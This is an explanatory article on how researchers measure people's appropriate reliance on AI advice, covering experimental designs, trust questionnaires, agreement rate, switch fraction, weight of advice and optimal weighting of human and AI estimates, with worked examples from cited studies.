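# Measuring appropriate reliance in human-AI decision experiments

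## What happens in these experiments, and what counts as relying on the AI?

Appropriate reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study it with experiments in which participants judge a series of cases, such as loan applications, medical images or product reviews. An AI system recommends an answer to each case, and the participants make the final decision. Some of the recommendations are wrong, and the researchers know which ones, so they can use the participants' answers to work out how much people followed the AI and whether they did so when it was right. Researchers use several measures for this, and the same set of answers can look like a success on one measure and a failure on another.

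### One trial, from first answer to final answer

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with a now typical set-up. A participant reads a hotel review, decides whether it is genuine or fake, and rates their confidence in this first answer from 1 to 7. The AI's advice then appears, in words such as "the AI predicts that the review is fake". The participant gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first, and rates their confidence again.

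Each of the 200 participants did this for sixteen reviews, after two practice rounds, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision on top of a base payment. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had weighed most in its prediction. The way the advice appears on the screen is called its presentation format, and most experiments of this kind compare formats. The researchers could tell whether each answer was correct because they took the reviews from an existing collection in which crowd workers had written the fake ones on request.

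The AI was a text classifier with an accuracy of 86%. A random draw of sixteen reviews would have given each participant about two pieces of wrong advice, too few to learn much from, so the researchers chose eight reviews the AI classified correctly and eight it got wrong. The drawback is that participants received advice no more accurate than chance, and they had no accuracy figure from which they could have known this.

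The procedure is older than its use with AI. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, studied human advice with what psychologists call the judge-advisor system. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they felt that research had overlooked the person who takes advice and then decides alone, because it dealt with either equals who decide together or individuals who decide without talking to anyone. In a judge-advisor experiment, the "judge" usually forms an opinion, receives the advice and gives a final judgment. Many experimenters had no "advisor" in the room and instead showed the judge computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier study, so using an AI as the advisor took little adjustment.

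In the older field, *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, found 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 alone, some in laboratories and some in organisations. AI researchers still use the same steps. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants make a yes-or-no prediction about a person from a profile, read an AI's prediction and explanation, and decide again. The study adds a check in which they must pick out the features the AI highlighted, so that they can't skip the advice.

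### Sequential and concurrent designs

In a sequential design, participants give a first answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. In a concurrent design, they see the case and the advice together and give only a final answer. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) chose the concurrent design in *Does More Advice Help?* because it resembles much real work, especially data labelling, where the AI's suggestion is on the screen from the start. The drawback is that researchers don't know what each person would have answered alone. Yan (2026) points out in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* that if people see the advice before their first recorded response, agreement cannot establish that they took it up.

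Asking for a first answer also has a drawback, because it changes the behaviour under study. Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three groups. One group judged classroom scenarios before seeing the AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who answered first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the teaching plan and the rationale that an expert panel had marked as best, compared with trainees who saw the recommendation first. When it was sound, they had 0.82 times the odds, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.13, which is compatible with no harm or a fair amount of it. *Thinking Twice* (2026) found a similar result with 130 people solving brain teasers. Those who had to try alone before using ChatGPT did better than those who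 had it from the start.

Schemmer and colleagues concede that someone who has already worked through a review comes to the advice prepared and may also be anchored to their first answer, which could explain why participants so rarely took up advice that would have corrected them. They suggest that researchers could instead estimate the first answer with a model of how people decide on the same cases without AI, though this would also be an approximation.

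Some designs fall in between. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 80 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In half of the trials, the AI's verdict was on the screen from the start. In the other half, participants could press a key to see it, which they did about 27% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

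### Why trust ratings do not measure reliance

Many of these experiments include a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Such ratings measure trust, an attitude that is roughly the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the advice. Either can occur without the other. A bank customer may distrust the adviser but still follow the advice because it is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation as a mistake. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload.

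In the hotel-review experiment, the highlighting barely changed average trust, which was 4.45 without it and 4.40 with it. Yet participants whose first answer was wrong took up right advice in 39% of cases with the highlighting and 30% without. A researcher who had only the trust questionnaire would have reported that the explanations had no effect. Participants who reported more trust were somewhat more likely to take up right advice and also to give up right answers for wrong advice, though both links were weak. This fits the idea that trust affects how much people follow an AI but does little to help them judge when to follow it.

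Correlations between the two can also mislead. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and agreement with the AI across all participants, which leaves more than 80% of the variation in agreement unexplained. The correlation was negative within each of the three explanation conditions for which the paper gives figures, though not significantly in one. A pooled correlation can still be positive when conditions differ in both average trust and average agreement, in which case it is poor evidence that more trusting individuals follow the AI more.

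People's opinions of AI advice do not always match how much they rely on it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not change their accuracy or their reliance. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students relied heavily on AI answers despite having little trust in them.

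Trust may still be worth measuring as a possible cause of reliance. Earlier studies had found that a general disposition to trust does not predict whether a person switches to the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sets out to test whether the trust a person reports after one problem predicts a switch on the next. But a trust rating does not show whether the person followed a given piece of advice, or whether that advice was right.

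### The eight patterns

A sequential trial yields a first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer, each right or wrong. That makes eight possible patterns.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened | Can it show the advice's influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person takes the advice and corrects a mistake | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person keeps a mistake against right advice | Yes |
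| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gives up a right answer for wrong advice | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person keeps a right answer against wrong advice | Yes |
| Right | Right | Right | Both are right from the start and nothing changes | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both make the same mistake and nothing changes | No |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The person drops a right answer that the AI had confirmed | No |
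| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person drops a mistake that the AI had confirmed | No |

The table assumes a question with two possible answers, so a person and an AI who are both wrong have given the same answer. With more options, they can give different wrong answers, and the bottom half of the table does not show those disagreements.

Schemmer and colleagues leave the four agreement patterns out of their measures. If the same answer appears at all three steps, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person abandons an answer that the AI confirmed, that can hardly be called reliance. Confirmation could still make people surer of a mistake or stop them from taking a second look. Researchers might detect these effects from the second confidence rating, but not from the final answer.

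In the face-matching experiment, Kokje and colleagues define agreement as the share of responses that match the AI's prediction. Participants in the on-demand trials mostly left that prediction unopened, and any match in a trial where they did so was a coincidence. The researchers therefore examined how readily people follow advice using only the trials in which it had appeared on the screen.

The person and the AI can agree from the start in most of an experiment's cases. For example, if a person would get 80 of 100 two-option cases right alone, an AI gets 90 right, and their errors are unrelated, then both are right in 72 cases and both are wrong in 2. They therefore agree in 74 cases before the person sees the advice. In the other 26, the AI is right 18 times and the person 8 times. Only those 8 cases can show whether the person resists wrong advice, and there would be fewer of them if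 the same cases were hard for both. This is a good reason to oversample cases the AI gets wrong.

People sometimes change their minds on a second look, so even a change towards the AI's answer doesn't fully prove that the AI influenced them. When there are only two options, anyone who first disagreed with the AI and then switches will end up agreeing with it. Yan had the group without AI give a first judgment, go through a neutral review and then judge again. A comparison group like this shows how much people revise their answers without advice.

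Researchers do not agree on what to call the patterns. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of the field, describes a "traditional" view based only on the advice and the final answer. A person who starts with the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it is over-relying on that view, because the final answer matches the wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues do not count this case as reliance of any kind.

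### From more reliance to appropriate reliance

Much earlier research tried to maximise reliance, under names like acceptance, utilisation or compliance. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons why that once made sense: researchers often assumed the advice was perfect, and the adviser's interests often differed from the client's. A financial adviser on commission, for example, wants customers to accept the product and gains nothing from their ability to tell good advice from bad. But when the adviser makes mistakes and its designers want users to decide well, increasing acceptance is a problem because users also accept more errors. A physician may follow an AI's wrong advice and miss a cancer they would have diagnosed unaided. Research on automation had already distinguished relying on a machine too much from relying on it too little, which Ibrahim and colleagues trace to a 1997 paper by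 Parasuraman and Riley that called them misuse and disuse.

The newer goal depends on people sometimes being able to spot the AI's errors. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the errors are random and nothing in the case reveals them, the most accurate policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average, and never follow it if it is worse. Judging case by case improves accuracy only when the errors have a pattern that a person can detect.

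A person with an AI can sometimes do better than either the person or the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues call this complementary performance and use it to test whether reliance is appropriate. In the 100 cases above, the person with the AI must get more than the AI's 90 right. Suppose the 74 agreed answers stand, 72 of them right. If the person takes the right advice in 15 of the 18 cases and rejects the wrong advice in 5 of the 8, the total is 92, which meets the test. If the person takes the right advice in only 12 of the 18 and still rejects the wrong advice in 5, the total is 89, which is nine more than the person would get right alone but one fewer than the AI would.

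In the hotel-review experiment, the AI alone scored 50% on the selected reviews, so the accuracy to beat was the participants' own. Their assisted accuracy did not differ significantly from it, going from 55.50% to 53.94% with the AI's verdict alone and from 53.85% to 56.30% with highlighting added. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a more demanding benchmark, which is the performance achievable by optimally combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's recommendation. This benchmark also requires participants to answer before they see the AI's recommendation.

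### How unsettled the measurement is

Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. No measure appears in all of them.

| Measure | What it captures | Studies reporting it (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How many final answers are right | 16 |
| Over-reliance | Following wrong advice | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Taking right advice after a wrong first answer | 10 |
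| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Keeping a right first answer against wrong advice | 9 |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting right advice | 8 |
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer after initial disagreement | 8 |

These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because the reviewers excluded studies whose only measures were accuracy, agreement or switching. The 22 that remain come from researchers who already wanted finer measures. Measures with the same name can also count different things. The formula for over-reliance in the review's appendix counts only cases where people gave up a right first answer for wrong advice, whereas the traditional view also counts mistakes that the person and the AI shared from the start.

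The experiments are more alike in their participants and methods. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mainly crowd workers, and half of the 22 list as a limitation their use of laypeople or of tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Twenty used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, including two that used both. Most of the evidence therefore concerns novices who had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice.

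## What do agreement rate and switch fraction show?

Agreement rate and switch fraction both measure how much people follow an AI, whether or not its advice is right. Agreement rate requires only the final answers, while switch fraction also requires a first answer for every case. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used both in an experiment with logical reasoning questions. They added a measure of how often people end up right after starting out in disagreement with the AI. The three formulas are:

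Agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's advice ÷ all final answers

Switch fraction = changes to the AI's answer after initial disagreement ÷ all cases of initial disagreement

Accuracy on initial disagreement = right final answers after initial disagreement ÷ all cases of initial disagreement

In the last formula, He and colleagues print the number of all correct final answers as the numerator, which could give values above 100%. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, count only the correct final answers that follow a disagreement.

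### High agreement without influence

A person can ignore an AI completely and still agree with it most of the time, because both are usually right. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, where the person alone gets 80 right and the AI gets 90, a person who never looks at the advice still has an agreement rate of 74%. If the researchers swap in an AI that gets only 70 cases right, the rate falls to 62%, even though the person's answers haven't changed.

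The table shows four ways of handling the 26 disagreements with the better AI, assuming that the person keeps all 74 agreed answers.

| What the person does in the 26 disagreements | Agreement rate | Switch fraction | Accuracy on initial disagreement | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 74% | 0% | 31% | 80 |
| Switches 13 times, always to right advice | 87% | 50% | 81% | 93 |
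| Switches 13 times, 8 of them to wrong advice | 87% | 50% | 19% | 77 |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 69% | 90 |

The switch fraction fixes the problem in the first row by leaving out the 74 cases in which the person already agreed with the AI, so someone who ignores the AI scores 0%. But neither measure shows whether people switched in the right cases. The two people who switch 13 times score the same on both, though one ends up with 16 more right answers than the other.

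Accuracy on initial disagreement does differ between these two people, but it is hard to interpret alone because it depends heavily on how often the AI is right. The person who always switches reaches 69% without judging the advice, but would reach only 20% with an AI that gets 50 of the 100 cases right. The measure also doesn't distinguish rejecting right advice from accepting wrong advice, since both lower the score.

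A real experiment produced a result close to the first row. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. Eight of them made provisional diagnoses before they saw the AI's. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's on 89% of findings, but this didn't reflect heavy reliance, because they had changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, 65 towards the AI's answer and 5 away from it. Seeing the AI therefore raised agreement by about half a percentage point. They switched to the AI's answer in roughly 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it.

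Agreement was high because most findings are absent from most dogs. The AI flagged only 11% of findings as present, and every answer on the form defaulted to "no". A radiologist who clicked nothing would therefore have matched the AI on 89% of findings.

### Moving to a third answer

When a task has more than two options, people can also switch to an answer the AI didn't recommend. In He and colleagues' experiment, 249 participants read a short passage and chose the best of four answers to a question about it, with advice that was right on four of every six questions. A participant might first choose A, see the AI recommend B, and settle on C. In the switch fraction, this person counts the same as someone who stays with A, because neither ended up with the AI's answer, even though the advice may have prompted the change to C. To detect this effect, researchers have to report moves to a third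 answer separately and compare them with how often people change their answers without advice.

The third measure also becomes harder to interpret because A and B may both be wrong, in which case neither staying nor switching can produce a right answer. If the AI recommends several options, even the agreement rate is harder to interpret, since a person could match the advice by choosing any of them.

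### Does asking for a first answer change behaviour?

Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may change how people treat that advice. Researchers still collect these first answers, largely to calculate measures like the switch fraction, as in *More Isn't Always Better*.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested this with 531 online workers. They read short descriptions of people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts and predicted whether each person would be arrested again within three years. They practised on 14 cases with feedback, then judged 25 with the help of a statistical tool that was about 66% accurate. One randomly assigned group saw the tool's risk score with the description. The other group answered first, then saw the score and could revise their answer. Everyone gave a probability and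 a yes-or-no prediction for each case.

The researchers expected people who saw the score before forming a view to be pulled towards it. In the yes-or-no predictions, agreement with the tool was 65.4% in both groups, and accuracy was nearly the same, at 57.4% for those who saw the score at once and 57.6% for those who answered first. The probability estimates showed the opposite of what the researchers expected. Final estimates were on average 16.1 percentage points away from the tool's when people saw the score at once, and 13.3 points away when they answered first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who had already given their own answer felt freer to accept the tool's, while the others wanted to show that they were not just copying it. The researchers did not test this explanation.

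The group that answered first also illustrates how much a single switch fraction can hide. These participants changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions, but only 68.3% of the changes brought them into line with the tool. In the rest, they abandoned a prediction that the tool shared. Counting both directions, in percentage points of all predictions, accounts for the modest rise in agreement:

61.7 (initial agreement) + 6.97 (switches to the tool's answer) − 3.23 (moves away from it) = 65.4 (final agreement)

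Participants and the tool initially disagreed in 38.3% of cases, so the switch fraction is 6.97 ÷ 38.3, or about 18%. But participants adopted the tool's answer 49.8% of the time when it predicted a re-arrest and only 14.8% of the time when it predicted none. The overall switch fraction is close to the lower rate because participants predicted re-arrest about twice as often as the tool did. The figures imply that in roughly nine out of ten disagreements, the participant expected a re-arrest and the tool did not.

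Some of these disagreements may have come from participants who accepted the tool's estimate. The screen showed only a probability, which the researchers counted as a "yes" if it was 50% or higher. Many participants used a lower cutoff. When their own estimate was between 40% and 49%, they predicted a re-arrest 44% of the time. Someone could therefore accept a risk score of 45%, answer "yes", and be counted as disagreeing with the tool.

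The radiology experiment had a different result, though with far fewer people. The eleven radiologists who saw the AI's output at once matched it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for the eight who answered first. The gap was wider for findings the AI flagged, which the first group marked as present 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The first group also agreed with the AI more when it was wrong. On findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least, the first group's accuracy was 96% against the second's 94% when the AI was right, and 62% against 66% when it was wrong.

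Fogliato and colleagues also estimated the AI's influence without needing a first answer. Their interface put a red triangle next to a finding if the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Findings just below and just above that threshold should be similar, so a sudden jump in how often radiologists mark them suggests a reaction to the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of findings with a confidence of 55% to 59%, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. For those who answered before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%. A regression over the full range of confidence estimated the jumps at 24 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

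The radiologists who answered first hardly revised anything, so much of the smaller jump probably came from the X-rays rather than the triangle. The difference between the groups is therefore better evidence of influence than either jump alone. But it measures only the triangle's effect near the 60% line, since the radiologists could see the AI's confidence on both sides of that line.

Results from other tests vary too. In their survey of earlier work, Fogliato and colleagues report that Green and Chen found slightly better predictions when people answered first, and that Buçinca and colleagues found less reliance on wrong advice. The trainee teachers in Yan's study also coped better with misleading recommendations after judging the scenario themselves. Because the effects are so uneven, researchers cannot apply a standard correction for having asked people to answer first. They should avoid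 comparing an agreement rate from a sequential design with one from a concurrent design, and they should copy a particular workplace's order of events if they want to know what will happen there.

### Similar agreement, different influence

Agreement can mislead even when every participant gives a first answer. Campagner and colleagues compared four medical diagnosis studies, all with a sequential design and most with a simulated AI. They report 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions in total, though the groups they describe add up to 314 people. In the largest study, 274 participants judged short endoscopy video clips. In the others, 21 medical professionals read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), 12 radiologists read 120 knee MRI scans, and seven orthopaedists read 12 spinal X-rays.

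In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini calculated the switch fractions for the same studies. The other figures in the table are from Campagner and colleagues.

| Study | Agreement rate | Switch fraction | Influence index | Self-anchoring | Decision impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 26–30% | 0.13 | 1.90 | 1.21 |
| ECG | 79% | 32% | 0.18 | 0.96 | 1.61 |
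| Spinal X-ray | 72% | 44% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Knee MRI | 71% | 13% | 0.00 | 6.94 | 1.06 |

The influence index is the rise in the person's agreement with the AI from first to final answers, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. In the 100-case example, if the person and the AI each answer "yes" half the time, they would agree in 50% of cases by chance. The initial agreement of 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.48, and the final agreement of 87% becomes 0.74, so the index is 0.74 − 0.48 = 0.26. The correction matters most when one answer is very common, as in the dog X-rays.

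Both people who switched 13 times would score 0.26, including the one who ended up with fewer right answers. So the index, like the switch fraction, measures how far people move towards the AI, not whether they benefit. Decision impact measures the benefit by dividing the odds of a right final answer by the odds of a right first answer, so a value of 1 means no change. The odds doubled in the X-ray study and barely changed in the MRI study, although the agreement rates differ by only one percentage point.

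The MRI radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw any advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the radiologists and the AI would have agreed in about 67% of cases anyway, which is most of the observed 71%. The influence index of 0.00 is probably too low, because the subgroups of these radiologists that Campagner and colleagues analysed all have values between 0.03 and 0.18. But the switch fractions show the same contrast, at 13% for MRI and 44% for X-rays. The X-ray figures come from only seven people and 12 images, so their exact values are uncertain.

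Self-anchoring compares how often people keep a mistake with how often they correct it when they are first wrong and the AI is right. Campagner and colleagues divide the odds of keeping a mistake by the odds of correcting one, with both odds calculated over all cases. If a person keeps 15 such mistakes and corrects 3 in 100 cases, the result is (15 ÷ 85) ÷ (3 ÷ 97), or about 5.7. A value above 1 means that the person kept more of these mistakes than they corrected.

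Campagner and colleagues prefer these odds to a rate among the 18 relevant cases because the calculation uses the whole sample. But the other 82 cases don't show how the person treats right advice when they are wrong. Adding 900 cases in which nothing changes would lower the result to 5.1, even though the person's behaviour is the same.

They also propose a measure called appropriate influence, which includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Such a case counts as appropriate if the person's confidence rises when both are right or falls when both are wrong. The score compares the share of appropriate cases with the share expected by chance. In the MRI study the share was 0.28, while their formula implies a chance level of about 0.55, which gives a score of −0.59. However, the chance calculation assumes that confidence always goes up or down. If a radiologist and the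 AI are both right and the radiologist's confidence stays the same, the case does not count as appropriate. A negative score may therefore reflect steady confidence as well as poor judgement.

"Switch fraction" does not mean the same thing in every study. Campagner and colleagues use it as another name for "deference strength", which is the number of switches divided by the number of times advice was given, rather than by the number of disagreements. By that definition, the MRI figure is 3% and the X-ray figure is 19%.

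### When the simple measures are enough

Agreement rate can be the right measure if researchers only want to know whether a presentation format changes how much people follow advice. If they assign people to formats at random and give everyone the same cases and advice, the groups have the same expected level of initial agreement. A reliable difference in their final agreement rates is then an effect of the format, and researchers don't need to collect first answers. If there is also a group without advice, researchers can measure how often its answers match the recommendations and subtract this from the agreement rate of people who saw them.

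Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, tested whether the source of advice matters to people when its quality is the same. Participants chose which columns of an unfamiliar dataset to use for a business report, and could request up to ten suggestions. Three groups received suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, a human expert or a group of analysts, respectively. A fourth group's suggestions had no stated source, and a fifth group had no suggestions. The researchers fixed the quality at seven relevant suggestions and three irrelevant ones. Because there was no known right number of columns to select, they adapted existing reliance measures to track how people used the suggestions. Usage differed between sources at various stages of the analysis. Because all the sources were equally good, this result is informative even without a score for right answers.

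He and colleagues predicted that participants who overestimated their own performance would rely on the AI less than those who judged their performance accurately, and their results supported this. Agreement rate and switch fraction are suited to testing such a prediction. To find out whether the overestimators were also worse at choosing when to rely on the AI, they needed relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which measure responses to right and wrong advice separately.

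## How is reliance measured when the answer is a number?

When people estimate a price, a quantity or a risk, they rarely end up exactly on the AI's number, so a switch fraction would miss much of its influence. Someone who first says 200, sees the AI suggest 300 and settles on 240 has followed the advice part of the way. In sequential designs, researchers usually measure such a move with the weight of advice:

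Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

In this example, the weight is (240 − 200) ÷ (300 − 200) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first answer, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's. Like the switch fraction, the weight doesn't depend on whether the advice was good, so it is 0.4 here whether the true number is 300 or 100.

### From human advisers to algorithms

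The measure comes from judge-advisor research on human advice. *Taking Advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997) found that people moved roughly 20% to 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) asked participants for the dates of historical events and also found that people gave their own answers more weight than the adviser's. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the adviser's.

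Yaniv and his co-authors often used a different formula, dividing the size of the move by the size of the initial gap and ignoring the direction of both. With their formula, a person who goes from 200 to 160 after seeing advice of 300 also scores 0.4, despite moving away from the advice, whereas the formula above gives −0.4.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) applied the measure to algorithmic advice in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In their first experiment, 202 online participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among participants told that the number came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told that it came from other people. Everyone saw the same number, so the label caused the difference. The researchers found the same preference in forecasts of songs' chart positions and predictions of romantic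 attraction. In a later experiment, national security professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their answers less accurate.

The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so moving towards the advice brought nearly everyone closer to the truth. If the algorithm had suggested 220 pounds, the same weight on advice, 0.45, would have made most guesses worse.

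### Where the ratio breaks down

A participant whose first guess was 163 pounds, the same as the AI's advice, has no weight of advice because the formula would divide by zero. Researchers have to exclude such cases. If the AI is accurate, this removes some of the participants with the most accurate first guesses, so the average describes those who started further off. Excluding them also removes any effect of having one's own answer confirmed.

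Weight of advice is unstable when the first answer and the advice are close but not equal. Suppose a person says 200, the AI suggests 204, and the person rounds their final answer to 205. Their weight of advice is 1.25. If the AI had suggested 300, the same change of 5 would give a weight of 0.05.

A real and more extreme case comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), in which about 400 online participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, then revised their estimates after advice from a language model. One participant went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. If 99 other weights averaged 0.5, adding this one would lower the mean to −0.20. The participant may have meant to type 448, but that would still give a weight of 2.7.

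Bo and colleagues dropped weights above 5 or below −5. Other researchers drop weights below 0 or above 1, or set them to the nearer limit. In a small sample, this choice can change the mean substantially. If five people have weights of −1.5, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the mean is 0.08 when every value is kept, 0.38 when the −1.5 is set to 0, and 0.48 when it is dropped.

Some values outside the range of 0 to 1 are not mistakes. A person may take the advice as a sign that their guess was much too low and go past it, or recount the jar after seeing an implausible number and move the other way. In one presentation format that Bo and colleagues tested, the AI left out the last step of the calculation, so participants had to work out the recommended number themselves. The weights in this format were more spread out, with some below 0 and some above 1. A rule that trims such values would change the results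 for this format more than for the others. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the rule before they see the data and checking whether the result holds under a different one.

### Averages that hide different strategies

An average weight of 0.3 often reflects a mixture of different responses rather than a typical move of about a third of the way toward the adviser's number. In *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, Soll and Larrick (2009) showed that people frequently kept their own estimate, sometimes moved about halfway to the adviser's, and occasionally adopted the adviser's number.

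The jar estimates were mixed too, though these participants favoured adopting the advice. The cut-offs that Bo and colleagues used to classify answers as reliant or not give a rough picture of the distribution:

| Weight of advice | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or less (kept the first answer or moved away) | 20.3% |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.5 | 19.0% |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.99 | 28.0% |
| Above 0.99 (adopted the advice or went past it) | 32.7% |

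More than half of the trials fall in the top and bottom rows, where people made little or no compromise.

This matters for accuracy as well as description. Suppose a person's errors and an AI's errors are independent and both average zero, with a standard deviation of 20 for the person and 10 for the AI. The mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) is then 400 for the person alone and 100 for the AI alone.

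If everyone goes halfway, each final error is half the person's error plus half the AI's, and the mean squared error is 0.5² × 400 + 0.5² × 100 = 125. If half the people ignore the AI and the other half adopt its number, the mean squared error is (400 + 100) ÷ 2 = 250. The mean weight of advice is 0.5 in both groups, but the second group's mean squared error is twice as large. Going halfway gives a lower error because the person's error and the AI's often have opposite signs and partly cancel.

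### Repairs

The simplest remedy is to report the whole distribution of weights alongside the mean. This reveals separate groups but does not make the ratio more stable.

Researchers can deal with this instability by using a regression instead of averaging the ratios from individual trials. The regression estimates how much the final answer changes, across all trials, for each unit of distance between the first answer and the advice. Suppose a person moves from 200 to 210 on advice of 204, and from 200 to 240 on advice of 300. The two ratios are 2.5 and 0.4, with a mean of 1.45. The regression slope (for a line through zero) is 0.40, because the trial with a gap of 4 has little influence on it. The regression also avoids division by zero when the advice equals the first answer. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024) develop this approach in *Mixed-Effects Regression Weights for Advice Taking*,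 with a model that lets the weight on advice differ between people and between questions. However, trials with distant advice dominate the estimate, so if people treat distant advice differently, the slope will not describe how they treat advice close to their own answer.

A slope is still an average, so it can't distinguish a group that compromises from a mixture of people who ignore the advice and people who adopt it. *Decline, Adopt or Compromise?* (Himmelstein, 2022) separates these cases with a dual hurdle model, which estimates how likely a person is to decline the advice altogether, how likely they are to adopt it outright, and how far they move when they do neither. In the example above, the people who all go halfway have a 0% chance of declining or adopting, while the divided group has a 50% chance of each. This kind of model can also detect if a new presentation format makes fewer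 people decline without changing how far the others move.

The measure can't show why someone repeated their first answer. They may never have read the advice, or they may have thought about it carefully and judged it worse than their own answer.

### What weight would be best?

With the same assumptions as before, a person who always gives the AI a weight of w has a mean squared error of

(1 − w)² × 400 + w² × 100

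Raising w reduces the contribution of the person's error and increases that of the AI's. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at (1 − w) × 400 = w × 100. Solving for w gives the general rule for independent errors:

Best weight = person's variance ÷ (person's variance + AI's variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the best weight here is 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8, with a mean squared error of 80. The table compares this with other ways of using the same advice.

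| What people do | Mean weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All ignore the AI | 0 | 400 |
| Half ignore it, half adopt its number | 0.5 | 250 |
| All go halfway | 0.5 | 125 |
| All adopt its number | 1 | 100 |
| 80% adopt its number, 20% ignore it | 0.8 | 160 |
| All use a weight of 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |
| All pick whichever number is closer to the truth | 0.70 | 61 |

Raising the weight of advice from 0.8 to 1 increases the error from 80 to 100, so a presentation format that raises the weight can make people less accurate even when the AI is much better than they are. Any fixed weight between 0.6 and 1 gives a smaller error than the AI alone. A weight of 0.5 gives a larger error than the AI alone, though still a much smaller one than ignoring the AI.

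The last row assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Nobody could carry out its strategy perfectly, since that requires knowing which number is closer to the truth, but it shows that a distribution of weights with peaks at 0 and 1 isn't always a bad sign. If the same share of people adopted the AI's number without regard to which was closer, the distribution would be the same but the error would be about 189.

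Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment moved more than halfway to the advice in 60.7% of trials, but their average absolute error did not change significantly, going from 45.7% of the true count to 47.0%. The researchers had deliberately given poor advice as often as good. If each final answer had been the closer of the first answer and the advice, the average error would have been 29.0%. On average, participants' estimates were 20.2% too low before the advice and 5.6% too low after it. This average can improve even when individual answers do not, because overestimates offset underestimates.

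The best weight also depends on whether the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Both might, for instance, underestimate the beans hidden in the middle of a jar. The general formula then needs the covariance of the errors, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations:

Best weight = (person's variance − covariance) ÷ (person's variance + AI's variance − 2 × covariance)

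| Correlation of errors | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error if all go halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 43 | 75 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 80 | 125 |
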